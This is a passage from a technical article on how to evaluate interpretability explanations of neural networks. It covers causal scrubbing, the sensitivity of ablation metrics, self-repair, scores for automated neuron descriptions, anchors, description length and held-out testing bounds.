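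The algorithm starts with an input, such as (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is right, D's activity on this input is interchangeable with its activity on any other input where at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, so the algorithm picks one at random, say (8, 0, 4). It then works backwards through the network. For A, it picks an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, it picks one that agrees on whether the second number is greater than 3, such as (1, 2, 6). For C, any input will do. It does the same inside each node, so A receives its first number from a matching input and its other two from a random one. Finally, it runs the network forwards on this mix of inputs and measures the loss against the original label. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

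Redwood Research tested a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The basic hypothesis was that two heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The score was 88% after adding a detailed account of where the first two heads get their information, 84% after adding one for the third head instead, and 72% after adding both. The score fell because a more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements. With both accounts added, a single run combined activity from up to 51 inputs.

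The team also studied induction heads in a two-layer model. These heads continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. The textbook account recovered only 35% of the loss. The team raised this to 86% by revising the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information through from the first layer, and treat three first-layer heads as a special case. Because the team made these revisions in response to low scores, the final figure should be checked on text that was not used to make them.

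A score near 100% means that removing all the information the hypothesis treats as irrelevant hardly changes the model's average loss on the dataset. This is evidence against any rival explanation in which the average loss depends on that information, unless the effects of removing it cancel out. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. One of the method's authors later wrote in the discussion below the article, "I don't really know what those numbers mean," and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. According to the same discussion, explanations of small modular arithmetic networks had held up well under causal scrubbing, so low scores are not inevitable.

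### False hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that the hypothesis permits. A hypothesis that every part matters and carries the entire input permits no swaps, so it passes automatically. Vague hypotheses also pass easily. In *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a network computes whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$, and the hypothesis is that it computes whether $x_0 > x_1$. The hypothesis passes because the test inputs run from 1 to 9, where the two comparisons always agree. They can disagree when negative numbers are included. For example, if $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1 = -1$, then $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ is false but $x_0 > x_1$ is true.

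Correlations in the dataset cause a similar problem. If two features always occur together, causal scrubbing can't distinguish a detector for one from a detector for the other. If an explanation names the wrong one, the mistake will only show up on inputs where one feature occurs without the other, and an explanation has to hold on those inputs to generalise.

Changes in the error can also cancel out across inputs. In another example from the same article, a network adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number is either −1 or 1, and a false hypothesis treats it as irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it with a random choice of −1 or 1. In a quarter of cases a 1 becomes a −1 and the error falls to 0, in another quarter a −1 becomes a 1 and the error grows to 4, and in the other half nothing changes. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers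 100% of the loss. Measuring the change on each input would reveal the problem, because half of the errors change by 2.

One of the method's developers defended the average in the discussion of that article, arguing that a model's output may contain random noise that doesn't affect its average performance. A researcher who wants to explain the average, on this view, shouldn't have to account for that noise. This is reasonable if the explanation is only about the average, but the average doesn't show whether the explanation holds for individual inputs.

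Scrubbing sometimes improves the model's performance. If a model uses a rule of thumb along with other parts that restrain it, an explanation that leaves out the restraining parts may overestimate what the rule contributes on inputs where it works. Redwood Research gives the negative name mover heads as an example of such restraining parts. Replacing two correlated sources of noise independently can also improve performance by making their sum less variable.

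A hypothesis can even add information about the right answer to the scrubbed model. For example, a model might have to predict a random-looking bit. It guesses on easy questions, where mistakes are lightly penalised, and says "I don't know" on hard ones. A false hypothesis claims that it computes the correct answer on hard questions. Scrubbing will then sometimes replace a hard question with an easy one on which the model happened to guess the bit that is correct for the hard question. The scrubbed model therefore gets many hard questions right, although the real model never answered them.

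As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis and look for those that change the score most. This should expose many omissions and cancellations, but the result then depends on how good the adversary is.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Ablation scores depend on technical choices that vary between papers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or the edges between them, what value to insert, which token positions to change, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two made the same six choices.

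They then retested the indirect object circuit. Its original score of 87% came from mean-ablating nodes at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. Inserting activity from individual three-name sentences gave lower scores than inserting averages, and ablating at every position also lowered them. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so ablating the edges outside the circuit at those positions is arguably the test that best matches their hypothesis. The circuit's median score on that test was well over 100%, so its output favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model's did. Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity to the ablation method in two other circuits.

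The score also depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then calculated a percentage, but one could also calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% by the original method. The percentages for the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts. The middle half of the individual scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average and still describe many single prompts badly.

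Miller and colleagues argue that part of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling the edge's activity from another input preserves this information, so the edge looks unnecessary, but zero ablation removes it, so the edge looks essential. In an earlier study, three circuit-finding algorithms all seemed to make mistakes on this model, but the study had run them with resampled activity and compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation required. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuit that resampling required, and adjusted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

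A faithfulness score therefore needs a description of the ablation used to measure it. Joshi and colleagues note that ablating a circuit can show that the chosen ablation has an effect on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour has a unique location. Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim, so that a circuit described as a set of edges is tested by ablating edges. They also recommend reporting worst cases along with averages. Later researchers have searched for the most damaging substitute activity, or certified that a circuit remains faithful throughout a region of inputs. Barez and colleagues argue for standardised evaluation and propose a protocol with five dimensions.

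### Self-repair

Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the model reacts to it. The backup name movers are an example of self-repair, in which later parts compensate for one that a researcher has disabled. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two quantities. A head's direct effect is what its output adds straight to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing later in the model reacted, ablating the head would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. Self-repair is the difference:

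$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Someone who relied on ablation alone would underestimate the head's contribution by 60%.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, including in a Pythia model run on a million tokens of ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the ablated attention head's original contribution, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying every ablation result by the same factor.

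Some of it doesn't come from other heads or MLPs at all. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified. For a head whose output goes only to the final residual stream, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

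Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02. The amplification adds 0.3 and the lost contribution subtracts 0.51 (0.5 × 1.02), so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in a 160-million-parameter model, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 for about 91% of tokens with resampled activity, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

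Other mechanisms depend on the task. *Copy Suppression* (2023) compares what each later head contributes to the indirect object task before and after the three name movers are ablated. The two negative name movers account for 39% of the total self-repair. These heads normally suppress names that earlier parts of the model are already predicting, so they have less to suppress when the name movers stop promoting the correct name.

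Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that one attention layer can compensate for the loss of another even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, a small ablation effect shows only that the model can work without a part, which is weak evidence that the part does nothing in the intact model.

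### Scores for attribution graphs

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues need different scores because they contain correction terms, called error nodes, that guarantee the right output even if the features explain very little. The researchers use two scores to measure how much a graph relies on the error nodes. Both start from the absolute strengths of the connections, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1.

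The replacement score is the share of paths to the output, weighted by strength, that start at the prompt's tokens rather than at an error node. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over the nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. This score is unrelated to the completeness criterion for circuits.

Suppose the output receives 0.8 of its input from one feature and 0.2 from an error node, and the feature receives half of its own input from tokens and half from another error node. Only $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ of the output traces back to the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.4. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.8:

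$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.67$$

The completeness score gives partial credit for a path that passes through a feature before ending in an error, but the replacement score gives none.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't capture several gaps in the graphs. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head moved information from one token and not another. They include only active features, so they can miss cases where the suppression of a feature was important. Most importantly, both scores describe the replacement model, so even a graph that scores 1 on both needs the perturbation checks in the original model.

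## Precision and how to measure it

Precision is how much an explanation rules out. An imprecise explanation can pass an intervention test because almost any result would agree with it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) illustrates precision with two accounts of a dropped object. One is that it falls to the ground because of gravity. The other is that it accelerates towards Earth at 9.8 metres per second squared, with slight variations by altitude and latitude. An object that accelerated at half that rate would refute only the second account.

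### How precision differs from other qualities

An explanation can be precise or true without being both. Each claim in this table is about how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object, and each has one good quality but lacks most of the others.

| Quality | Claim | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A long table of exact outputs for every sentence, copied by mistake from another model | It is false of GPT-2 small, omits the mechanism and is not simple |
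| Faithfulness | "The three name movers affect which name comes out" | It omits the other 23 heads and doesn't specify the effect |
| Completeness | "The circuit is the whole model" | It singles out no parts and rules out almost nothing |
| Simplicity | "One neuron in the first layer affects the answer", when that neuron has no effect | It is false, vague and incomplete |

Completeness and faithfulness overlap, because the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used includes the case of removing nothing, which is the faithfulness test.

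Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in their companion paper on what counts as a mechanistic explanation. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. Precision is independent of both, because a claim about outputs or intermediate steps can be exact or vague.

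### The explanatory-virtues framework

*Evaluating Explanations* collects the qualities that four traditions in the philosophy of science look for in a theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these qualities virtues because they think an explanation that has them is more likely to be true. The virtues include accuracy, precision, simplicity, consistency, falsifiability and fruitfulness, which is success on observations that were not available when the explanation was devised.

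They define accuracy as $P(x \mid E)$, the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data $x$. Precision is an expected log-probability:

$$\text{Prec}(E) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log P(x \mid E)\right]$$

Researchers take this expectation assuming the explanation is true, so the data in the formula come from the explanation's own predictions. They can therefore calculate its precision before observing the model, whereas its accuracy depends on what the model does.

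Precision has two components. Power is the precision of the predictions for each observation taken separately, and unification is the precision the explanation adds by linking observations. Suppose an explanation predicts that a model will give the same yes-or-no answer to a question and its paraphrase, but not which answer. Taken separately, each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so the power is −2 bits. Only two of the four combinations of answers remain possible, so the precision is −1 bit. Unification is the difference, 1 bit.

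Ayonrinde and Jaburi also grade four existing methods. A method earns full marks for precision if it rewards risky predictions in a measurable way, and none if it fails to penalise vague ones. They favour compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed bound on the model's performance, because a more precise explanation allows a tighter bound. Circuit research concentrates on faithfulness and falsifiability. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders mainly on accuracy and simplicity, and some autoencoder features affect the output so little that their activations are effectively free parameters. Clustering, which groups similar inputs and represents each group by one example, is usually too crude to be accurate. The grades are their judgements about what each method rewards, and they did not measure how precise particular explanations are. In their view, the most important virtues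 are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary, rather than precision.

### Counting in bits

Suppose a model chooses among 64 tokens that we initially consider equally likely. Our uncertainty is $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits. An explanation that narrows the choice to four equally likely tokens leaves $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so it removes 4 bits if the model does choose one of the four. The chosen token had a probability of 1/4 under the explanation and 1/64 under a uniform guess, which makes the result 16 times as likely under the explanation. This is also why a risky prediction earns more support when it succeeds.

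Log loss, which penalises wrong predictions, is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the explanation assigned to the token the model actually produced. If the explanation assigns zero probability to the other 60 tokens and the model produces one of them, the loss is infinite. To avoid this, a researcher can divide 90% of the probability equally among the four predicted tokens and the remaining 10% equally among the other 60. The loss is then 2.15 bits if the model produces one of the four and 9.23 bits if it doesn't. A uniform guess over all 64 tokens has a loss of 6 bits, so the explanation's loss is 3.85 bits lower than that when it is right and 3.23 bits higher when it is wrong.

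| Probability given to the four tokens | Bits saved when right | Bits saved when wrong | Average if right 90% of the time | Average if right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| 90% | 3.85 | −3.23 | 3.14 | 1.02 |
| 60% | 3.26 | −1.23 | 2.81 | 1.47 |

An explanation saves the most bits on average when its stated probability matches how often it is right. The table also shows that an explanation can be more precise than its accuracy justifies. The explanation with 90% confidence would save 3.14 bits on average if it were right 90% of the time, and this is its precision measured against a uniform guess. If it is right only 60% of the time, it saves 1.02 bits, which is 2.12 bits less. Stating 60% would have saved 1.47 bits, so overconfidence accounts for only 0.45 bits of the shortfall. The rest comes from being right less often.

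### Simulating a neuron from its description

Most descriptions of neurons and features are English phrases, such as "days of the week", that come with no probabilities. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to score these descriptions by simulation. GPT-4 reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a short description. It then predicts, from the description alone, how strongly the neuron will respond to each token in a set of passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

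According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, the team described all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The course notes in Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* give an average of 0.147 for layer 10. The average rose to 0.718 when the researchers searched the layer's activations for directions that were easy to describe, instead of using individual neurons. The low scores may therefore be largely due to using single neurons, since no short phrase can describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

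### Retrieval precision and recall

Another approach is to treat the description as a search query. Suppose we have 1,000 texts. A description matches 80 of them, the neuron fires on 50, and 40 texts are in both groups. Then

$$\text{retrieval precision} = \frac{40}{80} = 0.5 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{40}{50} = 0.8$$

Only half of the texts that fit the description activate the neuron, so the description's precision is 0.5. It covers four fifths of the texts that do activate the neuron, so its recall is 0.8. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.62 here. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because the description is right about 950 of the 1,000 texts, the same number as a claim that the neuron never fires.

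EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall but low retrieval precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect retrieval precision but misses every "stop" after "won't".

Retrieval precision measures correctness, not how much an explanation rules out. Read literally, the description with a retrieval precision of 0.5 gives a definite yes or no for all 1,000 texts, so it is as precise as possible in the second sense, but it is wrong about 50 of them. Log loss can measure both on one scale if we use the description to assign each text a probability that the neuron fires. Knowing only that the neuron fires on 5% of texts, we would need about 286 bits to record which texts it fires on. With the description, we would expect it to fire on 50% of the matching texts and about 1%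 of the rest, and would need about 160 bits, so the description removes 44% of the uncertainty.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured retrieval precision and recall for 300 of the GPT-4 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 by simulation. To look for false matches, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. To look for omissions, they collected tokens that did activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. One neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 descriptions, the simulation score did not predict the F1 score (the correlation was −0.1).

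The descriptions were still much better than random ones, which had an F1 score of zero. Huang and colleagues also chose the test sentences to expose errors, so 0.64 is not the retrieval precision on ordinary text.

A poor description can get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, none of the ten passages could reveal the mistake.

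A description may also be right about when a neuron fires without explaining how it affects the model's output. Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts such as "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is" to test whether neurons described as representing a concept controlled the answer. On most tasks, the neurons they chose using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, with the exception of neurons described as responding to numbers.

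### Detection scoring and the choice of examples

Detection scoring tests an explanation on more texts where the feature is inactive. In this method, from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads a description and a whole passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In a related test, fuzzing, particular tokens are highlighted and the model is asked whether they activate the feature. Detection costs about a sixth as much as the cheaper form of simulation, so researchers can afford to test more passages. Detection and simulation scores agreed with human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.59 and 0.60), and fuzzing scores agreed more closely (0.69).

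Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. With this balance, false matches make up a smaller share of all matches than they would in ordinary text. In the example with 1,000 texts, the description matches 80% of the active texts and 40 of the 950 inactive ones, or about 4%. On a balanced test it would match about 80 active passages and 4 inactive ones, for a retrieval precision of 0.95 instead of 0.5. A balanced test is a reasonable way to compare descriptions of the same feature, but researchers need to reweight the results by how often the feature fires to estimate how often a match in ordinary text is correct.

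The description also depends on which passages the explainer model is given. When it was given only those with the strongest activations, it wrote concise, specific descriptions that failed on weaker activations. Examples from the full range of activations led to descriptions that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be meaningful.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores used to evaluate explanations. They started with the correct labels for what a neuron responds to, then either deleted half at random or added enough false ones to double the number. A sound score should fall in both cases. Recall never fell when they added false labels, and retrieval precision fell for only 46% of neurons when they deleted true ones. The F1 score fell for at least 93% of neurons in both tests. Correlation also did well on randomly sampled inputs,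 but when half of the sample came from the strongest activations, as in the simulation test, it fell for only 60% of neurons after false labels were added. Most failures came from neurons that rarely fire, which is a serious problem for sparse autoencoders because their features are meant to fire rarely.

Randomly chosen inactive passages are usually easy to reject. A passage about gardening doesn't show whether a feature for "stop" depends on the preceding word. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder cases, where the feature is inactive but a similar feature fires. It also uses separate articles for writing and testing the descriptions.

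### Recent automated descriptions

Descriptions have improved since 2023, but many are still too broad. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could use a description to write text that activates the feature, covering two layers in each of three models. The default descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, scored between 16% and 38%. Descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 19% and 56%. The highest scores, between 27% and 58%, came from a model that He and colleagues trained to write descriptions, using the feature's response to the resulting text as the reward.

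In one case, Neuronpedia described a feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML written from this description didn't activate the feature at all. The trained model described the same feature as references to the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a sentence written from that description activated the feature strongly.

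This test can expose descriptions that are too broad, but not ones that are too narrow. If a feature responds to five programming languages and the description mentions only Dart, every sentence written from it may still activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues found this bias in all tests that rely on generated inputs. The training reward has the same bias because it depends only on the strongest activation among the generated texts. A separate score used by He and colleagues measures how well a description identifies the inputs that activate a feature, and their model had the best result in five of the six layers.

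*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how a description can be too broad and still get a perfect score. Suppose a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the dataset never contains "Tom" in any other context. The description "the word 'Tom'" will then fit every example, including held-out ones from the same dataset. In an informal check, the researchers had language models convert descriptions into exact text-matching patterns. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect, with F1 scores above 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

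These scores may also be too coarse to compare methods. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers have struggled to show statistically significant differences between sparse autoencoder designs using automated description scores. Researchers also cannot check the descriptions against known correct ones because, as *DECODE* (2026) points out, nobody has established the true meaning of each feature.

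### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, use precision in the retrieval sense to explain individual predictions. An anchor is a rule about the input that nearly guarantees the model's prediction. For example, if a classifier labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor might be that the sentence contains both "not" and "bad". To test it, the algorithm keeps those two words, randomly replaces others, and checks whether the label stays the same. For an input $x$, a model $f$ and a rule $A$,

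$$\text{precision}(A) = P\left(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\right)$$

$$\text{coverage}(A) = P\left(z \text{ satisfies } A\right)$$

where $z$ is a randomly altered input. Coverage differs from recall because it is a share of all inputs. In the example with 1,000 texts, the description's coverage is 0.08 and its recall is 0.8.

The algorithm can't test every possible sentence, so it searches for a rule that it can say, with a stated level of confidence, has precision above a threshold such as 95%. Suppose we test one rule, chosen in advance, and the label stays the same in all $n$ samples. If the true precision were below 95%, the probability of this result would be less than $0.95^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 59$. So if the label stays the same in all 59 samples, we can be 95% confident that the rule's precision is at least 95%.

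If some samples fail, the algorithm uses a bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For an observed success rate $\hat{p}$, it rejects any possible true precision $q < \hat{p}$ for which

$$n\left[\hat{p}\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{q} + (1-\hat{p})\ln\frac{1-\hat{p}}{1-q}\right] > \beta$$

For a single rule and 95% confidence, $\beta$ is $\ln 20$, or about 3. With a success rate of 98%, it takes about 250 samples to establish that the precision is above 95%. The real algorithm uses a larger $\beta$ because it compares many rules, and one might pass by luck. It builds up rules one condition at a time and draws most of its samples for candidates that are hard to tell apart. Among the rules that pass, it picks the one with the highest coverage. Otherwise it could return the entire sentence, which has perfect precision but applies to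 almost nothing else.

The guarantee covers only the distribution of altered inputs, so it may not hold for real sentences that differ from them. An anchor describes which inputs produce a label but doesn't identify any part of the model, so it isn't a mechanistic explanation.

### Description length

More precise explanations tend to be longer. Description length measures this cost in bits, so researchers can add it to the log loss:

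$$\text{total length} = L(E) + L(x \mid E)$$

$L(E)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the explanation $E$, and $L(x \mid E)$ is the number needed to specify the data $x$ to someone who already has the explanation. Surprise accounting applies a sum similar to $L(E) + L(x \mid E)$ to mechanistic explanations.

Suppose one explanation of the model with 64 tokens takes 400 bits and always narrows the choice to four tokens, including the right one. The total for $n$ predictions is $400 + 2n$ bits, compared with $6n$ without an explanation, so the explanation lowers the total after 100 predictions. A more detailed explanation takes 10,000 bits and always gives the exact token. Its total is lower than the first explanation's after 4,800 predictions. Which explanation is better therefore depends on how much behaviour it has to cover.

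Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a similar trade-off to define when an explanation is hard to vary. The explanation $E$ must be at a local maximum of $\log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$, where $k$ measures complexity, so no small edit improves the fit by enough to justify the complexity it adds.

Measuring simplicity by description length instead of sparsity can change which sparse autoencoder seems simplest. Researchers usually use sparsity, which counts the active features. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 features needs 20 of them to reconstruct an activation vector, while one of 262,144 features needs only 17 for the same accuracy. The larger dictionary is simpler by sparsity. But identifying each active feature takes 14 bits in the smaller dictionary and 18 in the larger one. If recording a feature's strength takes another 8 bits, the totals are $20 \times 22 = 440$ bits and $17 \times 26 = 442$ bits, so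 the larger dictionary has no advantage in description length.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) proposed evaluating sparse autoencoders by description length. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this avoids splitting features unnecessarily, provides a principled way to choose the dictionary size, and ensures a unique explanation. Ayonrinde co-wrote both papers, so this assessment is not independent. The description length also depends on the code used to write down the features, and the bits needed to list the active features don't include those needed to explain what the features mean.

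### Why one number is not enough

Log loss comes closest to measuring both precision and correctness in a single number, and adding description length also accounts for simplicity. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) keeps faithfulness and complexity as separate measures and treats interpretability as a constrained optimisation problem. But even a combined score can miss important failures.

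To calculate log loss, someone has to turn the words of an explanation into probabilities. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contained the phrase "related to", which is similarly unclear. If researchers settle the meaning after seeing the results, they can make a vague description look both precise and correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for writing explanations. The text-matching patterns used to check feature descriptions are a simple version of this, but they can't easily express a concept such as sarcasm.

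A score without a penalty for length will favour an explanation as long as the model itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a full record of the network's calculations on an input, which they call the straightforward explanation. It is precise, accurate and falsifiable, but it compresses nothing. A length penalty rules it out, but a shorter explanation is not necessarily easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no more enlightening.

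Averages can also hide large errors on rare inputs. Suppose a model behaves exactly as explained except on one input in 10,000, and the explanation gives the exceptional behaviour a probability of 1 in 10,000 on every input. The loss on the exceptional input is 13.3 bits, but the average over all inputs is only 0.0015 bits. If the exception is a dangerous response to a particular phrase, the average loss will be very low even though the explanation does not predict when the response will occur. Reporting the worst individual losses would reveal the problem, but only if the test includes that phrase.

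## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

The most direct way to test whether an explanation generalises is to use it to predict what the model will do on held-out inputs, which are inputs that played no part in finding the explanation. Machine learning researchers have long tested models on held-out inputs, but when they test an explanation, they compare its predictions with what the model actually does, even if the model gets the task wrong.

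### How to run a held-out test

The order of the steps matters. The researcher first fixes the explanation and its scope, then writes down a prediction and a rule for scoring it, and only then draws fresh inputs and runs the model. Finally, the researcher compares the score with that of a forecast made without the explanation.

A researcher studying the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small might predict that, on new sentences from the same templates, the circuit running alone will prefer the same name as the whole model. They have to choose the type of ablation in advance, and they need a baseline. The model prefers the correct name 99.3% of the time, so forecasting "the correct name" for every sentence would be right that often without looking inside the model. A circuit that agreed with the model on 99% of sentences would do slightly worse. Only sentences on which the model often prefers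 the wrong name can show whether the circuit predicts much better than this baseline. Null models, such as untrained networks, provide another comparison.

Researchers can also let someone else keep the test data. In AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, run by a Stanford group, entrants submit code that forecasts whether an AI system answered a benchmark question correctly. The platform runs the code on responses it has never released and scores the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Entrants don't have to explain anything, so forecasts like theirs are a baseline that an explanation should have to beat.

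### What the sample size guarantees

Suppose each input gets a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher draws $n$ inputs independently from a distribution $P$. Let $\hat{s}$ be the average score on these inputs and $s$ the true average over $P$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two are far apart:

$$P\left(|\hat{s}-s| \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

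$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 inputs the margin of error is about 0.043, so an explanation that scores 0.90 has a true average between roughly 0.86 and 0.94. The margin doesn't depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the explanation.

This holds only if the researcher fixed the explanation before seeing the inputs. Suppose they instead choose the best-scoring circuit on those same 1,000 inputs, from all the subgraphs of a network with 32,000 edges. Each edge can be in or out, so there are $2^{32{,}000}$ candidates, and some might score well by luck. To be safe, the bound has to hold for every candidate at once. Adding up their chances of a large error multiplies the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality by the number of candidates $N$, and the margin becomes

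$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln 40}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{22{,}181 + 3.7}{2{,}000}} \approx 3.3$$

A score between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1, so this bound says nothing. Smaller searches cost less:

| Candidates compared on the same 1,000 inputs | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.055 |
| Every circuit with exactly 100 of the 32,000 edges | 0.58 |
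| Every possible circuit | 3.3 |

Reducing the last margin to 0.043 would take about 6 million inputs. The bound is a worst case, and many of the candidates are nearly identical, so the chosen circuit may well generalise, but its score on the discovery set doesn't guarantee that. Scoring it once on 1,000 new inputs restores the margin of 0.043. If the researcher then revises the circuit because of the result, those inputs become part of the discovery set, and the next version needs new ones.

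The scores also have to be bounded, which rules out the percentages that Miller and colleagues calculated for single prompts, because those have no upper limit. Log loss is bounded if the explanation never gives any outcome a probability close to zero. In the earlier example with 64 tokens, the loss was either 2.15 or 9.23 bits, so the margin for 1,000 inputs is 0.043 times the difference between those losses, or about 0.30 bits. When two forecasts are compared on the same inputs, the difference in their scores can range from −1 to 1, which doubles the margin to 0.086.

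Researchers can easily overestimate how independent their test inputs are. A thousand sentences from 15 new templates are good evidence about those templates, but for a claim about templates in general, the sample size is closer to 15, which gives a margin of error of 0.35.

An explanation that predicts every test input correctly may still fail on others. If it fails on a proportion $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. This equals 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. A thousand successes are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence would take about 3 million successes, which is one reason to look for ways to estimate rare failures without sampling.

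None of these guarantees covers distribution shift. If a fifth of later inputs are of a new kind, the average score could be up to a fifth lower than the test estimate. If all of them are new, the test result provides no guarantee about the average score.

### Simplified models that diverge on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a model's activations before interpreting them, for example by plotting only the few directions in which the activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) put the simplified activations back into the model and checked whether its outputs stayed the same, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

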